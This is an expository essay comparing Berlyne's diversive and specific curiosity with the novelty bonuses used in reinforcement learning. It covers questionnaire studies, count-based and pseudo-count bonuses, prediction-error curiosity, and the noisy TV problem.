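# Diversive and specific curiosity in agents driven by novelty bonuses

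## Two kinds of exploration, and agents that are paid to explore

Psychologists who study curiosity distinguish two kinds of exploration. Daniel Berlyne, a psychologist at the University of Toronto whose work underlies most later research on the subject, called them diversive and specific. *Diversive exploration* is a search for stimulation from any source, typically when there is too little of it. Someone flicking through television channels on a dull evening, for example, will settle for anything lively enough. *Specific exploration* aims to resolve one particular uncertainty. Someone reading a detective novel to learn who did it is exploring in this way, and a lively television programme would not satisfy them.

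In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. To encourage exploration, designers often give the program a *bonus*, an extra reward for reaching something unfamiliar or for failing to predict what comes next. Researchers commonly describe the resulting behaviour as curiosity, and whether that description fits depends partly on which kind of exploration the bonus produces.

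### Berlyne's scheme

In 1954, Berlyne sorted curiosity by what arouses it. New or ambiguous sights, sounds and smells arouse *perceptual curiosity* in both animals and humans, leading them to look, listen and sniff. Complex ideas and unknowns arouse *epistemic curiosity*, a drive to know, which he thought only humans had. As McNary (2024) recounts in a re-analysis of his work, Berlyne distinguished specific from diversive exploration later, in his 1960 book *Conflict, Arousal, and Curiosity*. *Curiosidad y exploracion* (Berlyne, 1970), the Spanish version of his 1966 *Science* article, presents the two distinctions together.

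The distinction between perceptual and epistemic curiosity has proved hard to maintain. In *Curiosity-driven exploration*, a 2023 review of the neuroscience and the computer models, Modirshanechi, Kondrakiewicz and colleagues point out that a lasting memory of a strange object is arguably knowledge, and that animals other than humans acquire knowledge too. Exploration can be specific or diversive with either kind of curiosity, since a person can want one particular glimpse or fact, or any glimpse or fact that will pass the time.

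Both kinds of exploration were hard to explain with the psychology of the 1930s and 1940s. Most theorists tied behaviour to survival needs such as food and safety, and Freud and some behaviourists held that animals act to keep stimulation low. Yet a hungry rat may inspect something new before it eats. Berlyne gave two biological reasons for exploring. First, the brain has to favour one response over its competitors and can't do this without the relevant information, so an animal that lacks the information benefits from getting it. Second, the nervous system works best with a certain amount of stimulation, and long monotony impairs it, so an animal with too little stimulation benefits from almost any change.

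In specific exploration, an animal is uneasy because it lacks some piece of information, and it turns to a source that can supply it. Berlyne reserved the word *curiosity* for that uneasiness. In diversive exploration, an animal lacks stimulation and looks for a suitable amount of novelty, surprise, complexity or variety, whatever its source or content. Berlyne added that the motives behind diversive exploration seemed to have nothing to do with curiosity.

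Berlyne argued that certain features make a stimulus worth exploring. He called them *collative* because each depends on comparing things present together or comparing the present with the past. *Novelty* is how unfamiliar a thing is from past experience. *Surprise* is how far an observation departs from what was predicted. *Complexity* grows with the number and irregularity of a pattern's elements, and *incongruity* is a clash between parts that do not belong together.

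Novelty and surprise are easy to confuse, but an example from Modirshanechi and colleagues shows the difference. Suppose a sequence of two stimuli repeats the pattern AAAB without end. B appears less often than A and is more novel in that sense, but anyone who has learned the pattern expects each B, so it is no more surprising than A. If the stimuli instead come in random order, with B still appearing a quarter of the time, B is both less familiar and more surprising than A.

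Much of Berlyne's evidence concerned where people look. In one experiment, he showed subjects pairs of animal drawings for ten seconds at a time, with the same drawing always on one side and a new one on the other. Over ten trials, the subjects spent less and less time looking at the repeated drawing. This shows that novelty attracts attention, but not what the subjects wanted from looking. A study with blurred pictures came closer to testing curiosity about a particular uncertainty. Subjects could press a key to replace a blurred drawing with a sharp one, and a sharp version of the same drawing worked better as a reward than a sharp drawing of something else. Berlyne described these results as preliminary. If they hold, the subjects wanted to know what the blurred drawing showed more than they wanted to see a clear picture.

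He found a similar pattern with ideas. Subjects read literary quotations, each followed by the names of two or three possible authors and the number of schoolteachers, out of a hundred, who had supposedly picked each name. Subjects were more curious when there were three candidates rather than two, and when the teachers' votes were more evenly spread. Both raise uncertainty as defined in information theory, $-\sum p \log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability of each answer. Two equally likely authors give 1 bit, three give about 1.58, and a 90 to 10 split between two gives about 0.47.

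In studies of diversive exploration, by contrast, monkeys shut in a box worked for as long as 19 hours at a stretch to open a door and see into the next room. People confined in a dark room with buttons that produced patterns of coloured lights preferred the most varied and least predictable sequences, though they had no question that the lights could answer. Several hours of monotony beforehand markedly strengthen such behaviour in both animals and humans.

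One experiment by Berlyne and his colleagues brought out both motives with the same materials. They showed subjects a simpler and a more complex figure, then asked which they wanted to see again. Subjects who had seen the pair for a second or less tended to choose the complex figure, while those who had seen it for three seconds or more tended to choose the simpler one. Berlyne suggested that a brief look leaves the complex figure unresolved, so people remain curious about it, whereas a longer look satisfies their curiosity and they choose by something more like aesthetic taste. The reversal is good evidence of more than one motive, but the role of taste is a guess, as Berlyne acknowledged.

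An animal's preference for novelty also depends on its state. In one study, rats could press a bar to change the lighting briefly, in a way that was either familiar or new to them. In a fifteen-minute training session, rats injected with salt water pressed an average of 11.7 times for the new change and 4.8 times for the familiar one. Rats given methamphetamine, a stimulant, preferred the familiar change, pressing 9.0 times for it and 3.9 times for the new one. Berlyne inferred that a stimulus is most rewarding when it raises arousal by a moderate amount. The reward from a given amount of novelty would then depend on how aroused the animal already is, and a highly aroused animal would prefer something familiar.

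### From diversive exploration to diversive curiosity

Berlyne called the channel-flicking sort of behaviour "diversive exploration". Most readers now meet the term "diversive curiosity" instead, a change that seems to have begun with H. I. Day. McNary, following an earlier review, finds the phrase in Day's 1965 doctoral thesis at Toronto. Byman (2001), in *Curiosity and Exploration*, a Finnish dissertation on how psychologists define and measure curiosity, credits a paper Day published in 1968. Day reasoned that if exploration divides into specific and diversive kinds, curiosity should too. Diversive curiosity was then the state that monotony or repetition brings on, which sends a person looking for entertainment or new experience.

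The phrase spread through questionnaires. The Epistemic Curiosity Scale of 2003 and the Perceptual Curiosity Scale of 2004 each had one subscale for specific curiosity and another for diversive. The phrase also entered later accounts of Berlyne's work. *The psychology and neuroscience of curiosity* (Kidd and Hayden, 2015), a widely read review, presents specific and diversive *curiosity* as Berlyne's own terms. Its example of the specific kind is monkeys that solve mechanical puzzles without a food reward, and its example of the diversive kind is rats that prefer the unfamiliar parts of a maze.

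The two kinds of exploration can be hard to tell apart. Berlyne classed monkeys' work to open a door as diversive. In both his case and the monkey example, a captive monkey works at a mechanism with no prospect of food, and an observer who saw only that could not say which kind of exploration it was.

McNary regards the change of wording as a consequential error. She argues that Berlyne applied the word curiosity only to specific exploration. She reviewed eleven questionnaires that drew on his work and judged ten inconsistent with his theory and one only partly consistent. Her reading fits the 1966 article, but her further claim that he *never* used the word for the diversive kind is harder to accept. Byman reports that Day and Berlyne held in 1971 that diversive curiosity also results from uncertainty but leads to the pursuit of entertainment or new experience. Byman may have supplied the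 phrase "diversive curiosity" himself in summarising them, or it may have been Day's and Berlyne let it stand, but either way the 1971 work is poor evidence that Berlyne never used the word in this sense.

Byman cites a proposal by the psychologists Voss and Keller to use "exploration" for observable behaviour and "curiosity" for the psychological state behind it. A person can explore a room without being curious about it, for example when looking for something lost. Calling the channel-flicker diversively *curious* therefore adds a claim about motive that the older phrase, "diversive exploration", did not include. It is tidiest to use "diversive exploration" for the behaviour and "diversive curiosity" for the motive that Day and later writers proposed.

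### Reinforcement learning and the bonus

A reinforcement-learning *agent* is a program that interacts with an environment, such as a video game, a simulated maze or a robot's physical surroundings. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a technical survey of the field, describes the interaction as a loop. The agent chooses an *action*, the environment returns an *observation*, and the agent uses the observation to update its internal state and choose its next action. In a video game, the observation might be the image on the screen and the action a movement of the joystick. The rule that turns the agent's state into an action is its *policy*. At each step there is also a *reward*, which is a number, such as the points just scored, and does not imply that the agent feels pleasure.

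Training adjusts the policy so that the agent collects more reward over time. Murphy writes the goal as the expected sum of all rewards. Many algorithms use a *discounted* version of the sum, in which later rewards count for less. The discounted return from step $t$ onward is

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number from 0 up to but not including 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 that lies ten steps ahead adds $0.9^{10}$, or about 0.35, to the return now. The *value* of a situation is the return to be expected from there on, given the agent's policy. A situation can offer no reward at all and still have a high value, because it leads somewhere that does.

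Agents struggle to learn when rewards are rare. Suppose a maze gives a reward of 1 at the exit and 0 everywhere else. Until the agent first reaches the exit, every route has returned 0, so the learning algorithm has no basis for choosing among them. Finding the exit by random wandering may take a very long time. Modirshanechi and colleagues cite experiments with long chains of decisions in which people reached the rewarding states up to a hundred times faster than artificial agents that searched at random.

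One remedy is a bonus, which is extra reward that the learning algorithm itself computes, regardless of the reward the environment gives. It is usually called *intrinsic reward*, and the environment's own reward is called *extrinsic*. Some bonuses shrink as the agent visits a situation more often, and others equal the error of a learned predictor on the latest observation. A *bonus-driven agent* explores because it maximises a bonus.

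Designers use the bonus in two main ways. In the first they add it to the environment's reward, so that the agent learns from

$$r_t = r^{\text{env}}_t + \beta\, b_t$$

where $b_t$ is the bonus and $\beta$ is a weight that the designer chooses. In the second they leave the environment's reward out and set $r_t = b_t$, so that the agent learns from the bonus alone. Take an agent at a fork, and ignore everything after the next step. The left path pays 1 from the environment with a bonus of 0.2, because the agent knows it well. The right path pays nothing but carries a bonus of 1. With $\beta = 0.5$ the left path totals 1.1 against 0.5, and the agent does best to take it. With $\beta = 2$ the totals are 1.4 and 2, and the right path wins. If the bonus replaces the environment's reward, the right path wins by 1 to 0.2, and the payment on the left has no influence at all.

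Modirshanechi and colleagues call the weighted sum the traditional approach in machine learning. For modeling the brain, they prefer two policies, one for reward and one for curiosity, that compete to determine the next action, because neural recordings suggest partly separate pathways. In every version, the bonus enters the return like any other reward, so future bonuses count too. An agent with a discount factor well above zero can learn to cross ten familiar rooms, each offering almost no bonus, to reach one it has hardly visited.

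### Two questions about bonus-driven agents

Modirshanechi and colleagues treat algorithms of this kind as computational models of curiosity, and many machine learning researchers describe them the same way. Berlyne's distinction between diversive and specific curiosity complicates this label.

The name "novelty bonus" does not settle whether such bonuses produce only diversive exploration. They may, because they reward whatever the agent has seldom met, regardless of what it is, and Berlyne defined diversive exploration by its indifference to source and content. But he also listed novelty among the features that arouse perceptual curiosity, which motivates specific exploration. His rats sought or avoided novelty depending on how aroused they already were, whereas the definition of a bonus does not require the agent to be short of stimulation.

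Berlyne's usage in 1966 implies, and McNary maintains, that diversive curiosity is not really curiosity. If that is right, bonus-driven agents are not curious, provided that bonuses produce only diversive curiosity and that whatever disqualifies the bored person flicking through channels also applies to the agents. Neither condition is obviously true.

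## How to tell diversive from specific curiosity

A child leafing through a picture book may be looking for something or only passing the time, and the two look much alike from the outside. Four questions help to tell them apart: what started the search, what it is for, whether something else would do as well, and what would end it. The answers differ between Berlyne's two kinds of exploration, diversive and specific, and between the motives behind them.

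| Question | Specific curiosity | Diversive curiosity |
|---|---|---|
| What sets it off? | Something that leaves a particular point unsettled | Monotony, or too little stimulation |
| What is the search for? | One missing piece of information | A suitable amount of novelty, variety or excitement |
| Would something else do as well? | Only if it supplied the same information | Yes, if it were lively enough |
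| What ends it? | Getting the information, or a distraction | Enough stimulation, whatever the source |

A single sign can mislead, because a bored person with diversive curiosity may still be picky about what to watch, and a person with specific curiosity may give up on their question.

### A stain on the wall

In *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022), Ady, Shariff and colleagues drew on research on humans and animals to work out what a curious machine would need. One of their examples comes from a detective story by G. K. Chesterton, in which a room is neat and ordinary except for a splash of dark fluid on a white-papered wall. The reader wonders how the fluid got there.

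The stain makes the reader curious because it doesn't fit the rest of the room. The reader wants to know how the fluid got on the wall. Another detective story, however good, would not tell them, but a friend who had read this one could answer the question as well as the next page. On that page, a waiter mentions two clergymen who threw soup at the wall. If the reader believes him, the curiosity ends.

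The reader could think about how the fluid got there without knowing the answer. The philosopher Inan coined the term *inostensible concept* for an idea of something one does not know, and Ady and colleagues explain it as a *known unknown*. The reader builds this idea from familiar ones, such as fluid and wall, without having thought of soup or clergymen. Any answer has to account for dark fluid on that wall, so the idea helps the reader decide where to look and recognise the answer on finding it. Someone flicking through television channels has no such idea to check the programmes against.

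A known unknown does not by itself make anyone curious. An office worker knows that she doesn't know how many bricks are in the building opposite, and may never wonder about it. Inan thought that a certain kind of interest was also necessary. Berlyne pointed to conflict between competing responses. Other theorists say that people must also feel they could find the answer. Ady and colleagues conclude that researchers still do not know exactly which situations make people curious.

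In 1994, the economist George Loewenstein described curiosity as a response to a gap between what one knows and what one wants to know. Byman lists some common triggers that Loewenstein gave: riddles, a sequence of events with an unknown outcome, a violated expectation, an answer on the tip of one's tongue, and the knowledge that someone else has the information. For example, expectant parents may want to know the sex of their baby because the doctor already knows it. None of these triggers depends on a shortage of stimulation.

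Ady and colleagues also argue that the situation that arouses specific curiosity must differ from the one that satisfies it. Rereading the line about the stain, for example, will not explain the stain. The same holds when a floorboard makes a peculiar noise underfoot and a person steps there again to find out whether their step caused it. The first noise raises the question, and a deliberate series of steps, each followed by the same noise, answers it. Diversive exploration has no such separation. Monotony sets it off, and an amusing sight can attract a bored person and satisfy them at the same moment.

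### A visit to a bookshop

Suppose a woman with a free afternoon wanders into a bookshop because she was bored at home. She has no particular book in mind, and a record shop or a film might have done as well. She will stop looking when something holds her attention or when it is time for dinner.

Then she picks up a novel and reads on the back cover that its heroine receives letters from a husband who died ten years ago. All four answers now change, although someone watching would see one continuous visit to the shop. The blurb has set off a new search, and she wants to know who is writing the letters. The other novels on the table can no longer satisfy her curiosity, but the bookseller might. Her curiosity will end when she finds out, or when her phone rings and she forgets about it.

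Byman reports the view that exploration cannot be specific and diversive at the same time, though one may follow the other. He also describes a child who leafs through an animal book, stops at a picture of a kiwi and asks whether it is a bird. If the parent doesn't know, the child may ask a teacher the next day. Byman uses the case to show how looking and asking questions combine. It also passes the test for specific curiosity, because the child takes the same question to another person.

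The two are harder to tell apart if the bored woman always goes to the crime shelf, so that a crime novel would do but a cookery book would not. The psychologist Krapp, whom Byman cites, argued that diversive exploration often follows a person's interests. Whether something else would do as well is therefore partly a matter of degree. Even so, choosing among crime novels differs from choosing among sources for one answer, because the novels share only a subject, while the sources must all contain the same fact.

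Wohlwill, another psychologist, found a simple division incomplete. In 1981, he proposed *inspective* exploration, which reduces uncertainty, and *affective* exploration, which people do for enjoyment. He regarded them as the ends of a continuum and thought most exploration mixed the two. In 1987, he added diversive exploration as a separate type.

Asking whether a substitute would do is not enough to identify specific curiosity, because affective exploration can also have a single target. Someone who plays a favourite song for the hundredth time wants that song and no other, yet may have no question about it. Asking what the listener is after distinguishes this from specific curiosity, because the listener wants an experience and is not missing any information.

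### Children with a new toy, and blurred pictures

If the checklist separates two motives, people's behaviour should change when one replaces the other. In the 1960s, the psychologist Corinne Hutt gave nursery children a novel toy and proposed that children typically explore a new object before playing with it. A child might first pull a lever to answer the question of what it does, then, knowing the answer, keep pulling it for the stimulation of the noise. According to Byman, Hutt counted play as part of diversive exploration.

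*Exploring a Novel Object by Preschool Children* reports two later studies that reused Hutt's object, a box with a lever that produced sounds and lights. The researchers offered it to children in a familiar place, along with three familiar toys, and watched them for 10 minutes in one study and 15 in the other. The children went from exploring the box to playing with it, as Hutt had suggested.

This order of events is some evidence for two motives. The children found another use for the box as it became familiar, whereas one would expect them to lose interest if only its novelty had attracted them. But the observers recorded behaviour on a checklist of twelve categories, so any claim about motive is an inference from that record. The children also explored mostly with their hands and less by looking or asking questions, and pulling the lever on a toy like this can be either exploration or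 play.

Experiments with blurred pictures control the motive more closely. In one that Ady and colleagues describe, Jepma and colleagues scanned people's brains while showing them blurred pictures, each followed by either a clear version of the same picture or a clear picture of something else. The matching picture produced stronger activity in the striatum, a region involved in reward and in relief from pain, and in the hippocampus, which is important for memory. Novelty alone explains this difference poorly, because the unrelated picture was probably the more novel of the two.

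Wiggin and colleagues tested whether people stop being curious once they get the answer. All their participants saw a blurred picture, but only some then saw the clear version. Those who saw only the blurred one rated their own curiosity higher on a ten-question scale. Ady and colleagues regard this study as a notable exception, because researchers have seldom tested this.

### What the questionnaires separate

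Unlike these experiments, questionnaires measure how curious a person tends to be in general. Early attempts to measure this often failed to separate diversive from specific curiosity. In 1961, Maw and Maw asked teachers and classmates to identify curious children by a four-part definition, which included scanning one's surroundings for new experiences and persisting in examining one thing. Berlyne and Day objected that the definition confused the raters because it described two forms of exploration.

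Day's questionnaire, the Ontario Test of Intrinsic Motivation, scored diversive and specific curiosity separately. It had 90 questions on specific curiosity, 10 on diversive curiosity and 10 to detect people who gave the answers they thought most respectable. Other researchers then gave it to people alongside other questionnaires and applied *factor analysis*, a statistical method that looks for groups of scores that rise and fall together. The method gives each scale a *loading* on each group, usually a number between -1 and 1, which measures how closely the scale is related to that group.

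Byman reports that in Olson and Camp's analysis of eight questionnaires, the three parts of Day's specific scale loaded on one factor at 0.88, 0.87 and 0.71. Day's diversive scale loaded on another at 0.52, together with measures of how easily people get bored and how much they like wild parties and other social thrills. The diversive scale also had a moderate correlation of 0.45 with *sensation seeking*, a taste for intense and varied experience that includes a willingness to take risks for it. At that level, one score accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the other.

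Spielberger and Starr found the same division, but their analysis is better evidence that specific curiosity is a single trait than that diversive curiosity is. Day's specific scale had loadings of 0.72 for men and 0.68 for women on a factor they called information seeking, and close to zero on a factor called experience seeking. His diversive scale had almost no relation to information seeking, but its loadings on experience seeking were only 0.21 for men and 0.37 for women, so the factor explained about 4% of the variation in men's diversive scores. The diversive scale has ten questions and the specific scale has ninety, which may partly explain the weak loadings, because shorter scales are less reliable.

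The number of factors also varies with the method. Langevin found two in 1971, which he called breadth and depth of interest. He said they might reflect the difference between diversive and specific curiosity, or equally the difference between a lasting trait and a passing state. Boyle found that some of the variation in his data came from whether a question had positive or reversed wording. Byman gave Finnish versions of five questionnaires to 529 fifth-graders. The best-fitting model had two personality factors, which he named Curiosity and Sensation Seeking, and a third factor that came from the method of measurement.

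Litman and Spielberger's Epistemic Curiosity Scale, published in 2003, is a more recent attempt to distinguish the two. In the answers of 739 undergraduates aged 18 to 65, questions about ideas formed one factor and questions about sights and sounds another. Litman and Spielberger then divided the questions about ideas into a diversive and a specific subscale. The final version has ten statements, and people rate how much they agree with each on a four-point scale. According to the University of Konstanz's *Epistemic Curiosity Scale* page, it is meant to assess a person's interest in exploring new ideas and finding out how things work.

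This scale correlated only minimally with sensation seeking, whereas Day's diversive scale had a correlation of 0.45. Day used "diversive" to mean a reaction to monotony, but in the later usage it means something closer to a broad appetite for learning. *Curiosity and information-seeking behaviour* (Wilson, 2024), a review of the psychological research, quotes a 2017 definition of diversive curiosity as an interest in exploring unfamiliar topics and learning something new. That definition leaves out boredom, so a person could score high on the newer subscale without tending to seek stimulation when bored.

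The specific subscale has a similar problem. In the German version from the University of Konstanz, its statements include being interested in solving a riddle and enjoying the search for solutions to a new kind of arithmetic problem. Agreeing with them shows that a person generally likes riddles and problems, but not that they are curious about the answer to any particular one. Someone who likes riddles may be happy with whichever one comes next.

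### Interest and deprivation

Litman later divided curiosity by how it feels. People with *interest-type* curiosity look forward to the pleasure of learning something. People with *deprivation-type* curiosity want to get rid of the unpleasant feeling of not knowing. Litman and Jimerson (2004), in *The Measurement of Curiosity As a Feeling of Deprivation*, gave 27 questions about this feeling to 321 participants and found three factors: a need to feel competent, discomfort when information is missing or inadequate, and a sense of urgency about solving problems.

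In a later test of the scheme, 355 students filled in six curiosity questionnaires. The scales fell into two related but distinct factors, interest and deprivation. The Epistemic Curiosity Scale belonged with interest, although one of its subscales was hard to separate from the deprivation scales, probably because both sets of questions concern a desire for knowledge. *Validity of the Interest-and Deprivation-Type Epistemic Curiosity Model in Germany* covers three German samples of 395, 191 and 249 people. In the first two, a two-factor model with ten questions fitted the answers better than the competing models.

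The types are also associated with different attitudes to risk. *Epistemic curiosity and self-regulation* (2015) found that, in an Italian sample of 151 people, those high in interest-type curiosity tended to expect good outcomes and take risks, while those high in deprivation-type curiosity tended to restrain their emotions and worry about what might go wrong.

The distinction between interest and deprivation differs from that between diversive and specific curiosity. Chesterton's reader might turn the page with pleasure or with irritation, but the question about the stain would be the same. Interest and deprivation are also both desires for knowledge, so neither describes someone who wants only to be amused. Studies of interest and deprivation are good evidence that people vary in how they experience wanting to know, but weak evidence for a separate motive to escape boredom.

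Berlyne and Loewenstein both thought of specific curiosity as unpleasant. The psychologist Silvia has argued that there is little evidence for this, and Ady and colleagues accept that it is hard to separate the discomfort from other reasons a person might have for wanting an answer. The checklist therefore leaves feelings out. A person can search for one particular fact whether or not they find it unpleasant not to know it.

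### Five properties of specific curiosity

Ady and colleagues listed properties instead of proposing a new definition. They chose five that they thought were especially valuable to a human, animal or machine learner, and allowed that there could be others.

*Directedness towards inostensible referents* means that a curious learner takes actions aimed at the thing it knows it does not know. Participants in experiments have spent tokens, broken seals on envelopes and sat through delays to get the answers to trivia questions. When Polman and colleagues put a trivia question on a placard beside a lift and noted that the answer was in the nearby stairwell, more people used the stairs. In the checklist, directedness is relevant to both what the search is for and whether something else would do. The placard gave the answer's location, but outside the laboratory a curious person often has to work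 out a plan, and Ady and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have studied this very little.

Diversive exploration is not aimed at a particular unknown, even when it involves planning. A bored person may make an elaborate plan, such as a trip to another city for a festival, without trying to find out anything specific.

*Cessation when satisfied* means that an instance of curiosity ends once the learner has the answer, and the learner stops seeking the observation that supplied it. By contrast, an animal will press a lever repeatedly for the same kind of food pellet. Fastrich and Murayama found that people who were curious about one trivia question were more likely to be curious about the next, whether or not they had received the first answer. They took this to mean that curiosity persists. Ady and colleagues reply that the first instance had ended and a new one had begun, with the participants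 still in a state of readiness. This reply is consistent, but it assumes that each question has its own instance of curiosity. Someone who defines an instance by the feeling could say that the curiosity never stopped.

Diversive exploration also stops, but it stops once the person or agent has enough stimulation, and whatever provided that stimulation may stay attractive. A comedy that cheered someone up on one dull evening may do so again a month later. If it doesn't, the person has more likely gradually become familiar with it than found an answer.

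*Voluntary exposure* is a preference for situations that make one curious, as when people buy mystery novels and puzzles. It comes before the first question on the checklist, because the person is still looking for something to be curious about. Loewenstein compared it to a gamble, in which a person accepts some discomfort after judging how likely a pleasurable answer is. The riddle statement on the Epistemic Curiosity Scale also seems to measure it. Diversive curiosity can lead to the same behaviour, since a bored person may choose a mystery novel. Boredom has no close equivalent, because few people seek out monotony for the pleasure of relieving it.

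*Transience* means that an instance of curiosity ends when something diverts the learner's attention. A shopper at the checkout may badly want to know about a film star's family quarrel, but forget about it by the time they reach the street. After people had failed to solve puzzles, Golman and colleagues offered them the solutions, either immediately or 24 hours later. Those who got the offer immediately were more willing to click repeatedly or do an unrelated task to see the solution. Ady and colleagues call this a partial demonstration, because the later offer reminded people of the puzzle.

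Some cases don't fit easily. The child who asks a teacher about the kiwi the next day seems to have kept the question overnight, and some authors describe curiosity that lasts for years. Ady and colleagues' account implies that the child became curious again.

Diversive exploration could be transient like specific curiosity, since a phone call can stop a person flicking through channels. But a distraction leaves a specific question unanswered, whereas a sufficiently interesting phone call gives the bored person what they were looking for.

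*Coherent long-term learning* means that curiosity works with attention and value to draw a learner to unknowns connected with what it already knows. The checklist has no item for this because it applies to one episode at a time. Ady and colleagues suggest that curiosity and lasting interests strengthen each other, but the evidence is early. In one experiment, Ruan and colleagues slowly revealed a gift card from an envelope to some participants and showed it at once to others. Those who had to wait to learn which shop the card was for had a better opinion of the shop afterward. Ady and colleagues say that extending this result from brands to topics of knowledge is a hypothesis.

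Diversive exploration could build knowledge of a subject to some degree. If Krapp is right that interests guide a bored person's choices, a reader who always goes to the crime shelf will learn a good deal about crime novels, even if on some days no blurb raises a question for her.

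## What count-based and prediction-error bonuses reward

We have to guess less about what a bonus-driven agent is seeking than we did about the woman in the bookshop, because the agent's designers specified its reward for exploring. Most of these rewards depend either on how often the agent has encountered a situation or on how badly a learned model predicted it.

### Counting visits

In a small maze, a program can keep a tally of visits to each room and make the bonus shrink as the tally grows. A common count-based bonus, which Strehl and Littman used in an algorithm of 2008, has the form

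$$\frac{\beta}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of visits and $\beta$ is the designer's weight. With $\beta = 1$, the agent receives 1 on its first visit to a room, 0.5 on the fourth, 0.2 on the twenty-fifth and 0.1 on the hundredth.

The square root comes from statistics. Suppose a lever in the room sometimes releases a reward, and the agent is estimating the lever's average reward. The margin of error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the agent needs four times as many pulls to halve it. The bonus therefore tracks how unsure the agent should be about a room's average results. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, point out that this lets theorists prove a limit on how far the agent falls short of the best possible behaviour. Theorists can't prove such a limit for a bonus that shrinks as fast as $\beta/n$,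 because the agent explores too little.

Being unsure about an average is different from having a question about a particular thing. Suppose an agent has found a locked door and has two rooms left to visit, one with the door's code written on its wall and one bare. Either room gives a bonus of 1 on the first visit and 0.71 on the second, although by the second visit to the room with the code, the agent has already seen it. The learning algorithm may later trace some value back to that room, but only after the agent has gone through the door, where it may find new rooms with bonuses of their own.

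### Counting images that never repeat

Counting exact repeats works poorly when the agent sees the world as images. In an Atari game, hardly any screen recurs exactly, so almost every count is zero and almost every screen earns the full bonus. Bellemare and colleagues addressed this in 2016 with a *pseudo-count*, an estimate of how many times the agent has seen something like the current image.

They started from a *density model*, a program that assigns each image a probability in light of the images so far. Let $\rho$ be the probability of an image before the model trains on it, and $\rho'$ the probability just after. If the model were simply counting, an image it had seen $\hat{N}$ times out of $\hat{n}$ would satisfy

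$$\rho = \frac{\hat{N}}{\hat{n}}, \qquad \rho' = \frac{\hat{N}+1}{\hat{n}+1}$$

These are two equations with two unknowns, and solving them gives

$$\hat{N} = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}$$

If one more sighting of an image raises its probability from 0.02 to 0.0297, the pseudo-count is about 2. If the probability rises only to 0.0201, the pseudo-count is about 196, because an image that hardly changes the model must already be familiar.

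The bonus was $0.05/\sqrt{\hat{N}+0.01}$, where the 0.01 prevents division by zero. This gives 0.5 for a completely new image, about 0.05 at a pseudo-count of 1 and 0.005 at a pseudo-count of 100. Bellemare and colleagues checked the pseudo-counts on *Freeway*, a game in which a chicken crosses a road. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero the first time, then rose on average in proportion to the real number of crossings, but stayed well below it.

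The method did best on *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game of trap-filled rooms in which points are so rare that most earlier agents averaged close to zero. Within 50 million frames, the agent with the bonus learned to pass consistently through 15 of the first level's 24 rooms.

The density model determines which images are treated as alike, and Bellemare and colleagues left open what the best notion of similarity would be. If the model groups images by overall appearance, it could group the room containing the code with the other grey rooms, and the agent at the locked door would receive only a small bonus for finding it.

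"Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation" also proves that *information gain*, which measures how far an observation changes a model's beliefs, never exceeds $1/\sqrt{\hat{N}}$ for the models the proof covers. So when an image's pseudo-count is high, the model has little left to learn from it. A low pseudo-count doesn't guarantee that there is much to learn, and an agent can collect a large bonus for an image that changes the model's beliefs very little. These beliefs are about how often each kind of image turns up, not about codes and doors.

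### Predicting what comes next

Another way to find unfamiliar places is to train a model to predict the agent's next observation and use the model's error as the bonus. Schmidhuber described agents of this kind in 1991. Predicting every pixel of an image is difficult and mostly pointless. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak et al., 2017) gives the example of leaves moving in a breeze. No model can predict where each leaf will be, so an agent rewarded for pixel errors could watch the leaves indefinitely, even though they don't affect it.

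Their remedy was to predict only what the agent can affect or what can affect the agent. A neural network turns each screen $s_t$ into a short list of numbers, or *features*, written $\phi(s_t)$. To decide what belongs on that list, they trained the network on a side task, which was to look at the features of two successive screens and work out which action the agent took between them. Moving leaves don't help with this, so the network has no reason to represent them. A second network, the *forward model*, takes the present features and the action and predicts the next features, $\hat\phi(s_{t+1})$. The bonus is the squared error of that prediction,

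$$\frac{\eta}{2}\,\lVert \hat\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

where $\eta$ is a scaling factor. If there were only two features, and the model predicted 0.5 and 0.2 where the true values were 0.9 and 0.5, the squared errors would add up to 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25. With $\eta = 1$ the bonus would be 0.125.

Pathak and colleagues tested this in a nine-room maze built on the video game *Doom*, with a reward of 1 for finding a vest. From a start 270 steps away by the best route, an agent without the bonus never learned to reach the vest, while an agent with it always did. From 350 steps away, the agent with the bonus got a perfect score in 66% of runs, and a version that predicted pixels never succeeded. Replacing 40% of the image with random noise badly hurt the pixel version, but the agent with learned features still got a perfect score. Agents given random numbers in place of the bonus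 never found the vest, so the prediction error was evidently a useful guide to where the agent should go.

### A coin and a television

Prediction error falls with experience only if there is something to learn. On a puzzle, for example, the model's squared error might start at 1 and halve with every visit. If the agent instead tosses a fair coin, with heads scored as 1 and tails as 0, the best prediction is 0.5. That prediction is wrong by 0.5 whichever way the coin lands, so its squared error is always 0.25.

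| Visit | Bonus from the puzzle | Bonus from the coin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.0625 | 0.25 |

From the fourth visit on, the coin gives a larger bonus than the puzzle. An agent that can choose either at each step does best by working on the puzzle two or three times and then tossing the coin forever.

Some designers replace squared error with *surprisal*, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigned to what actually happened. The coin causes the same problem here, because even a perfect model's average surprisal equals the event's entropy, the uncertainty that Berlyne varied in his literary quotations. A fair coin toss has 1 bit of entropy, as does a quotation with two equally likely authors. A reader who learns the author's name has no uncertainty left about that quotation, but each new toss gives the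 agent another bit of surprisal.

Researchers call this the *noisy TV problem*, after a thought experiment about an agent in front of a television that shows static. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) ran the experiment in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*. They had trained agents on bonuses alone in 54 environments, mostly Atari games, where the agents often scored well even though the game's points were not part of their reward. They had seen no trouble from randomness in those games, so they designed a case where it would cause trouble.

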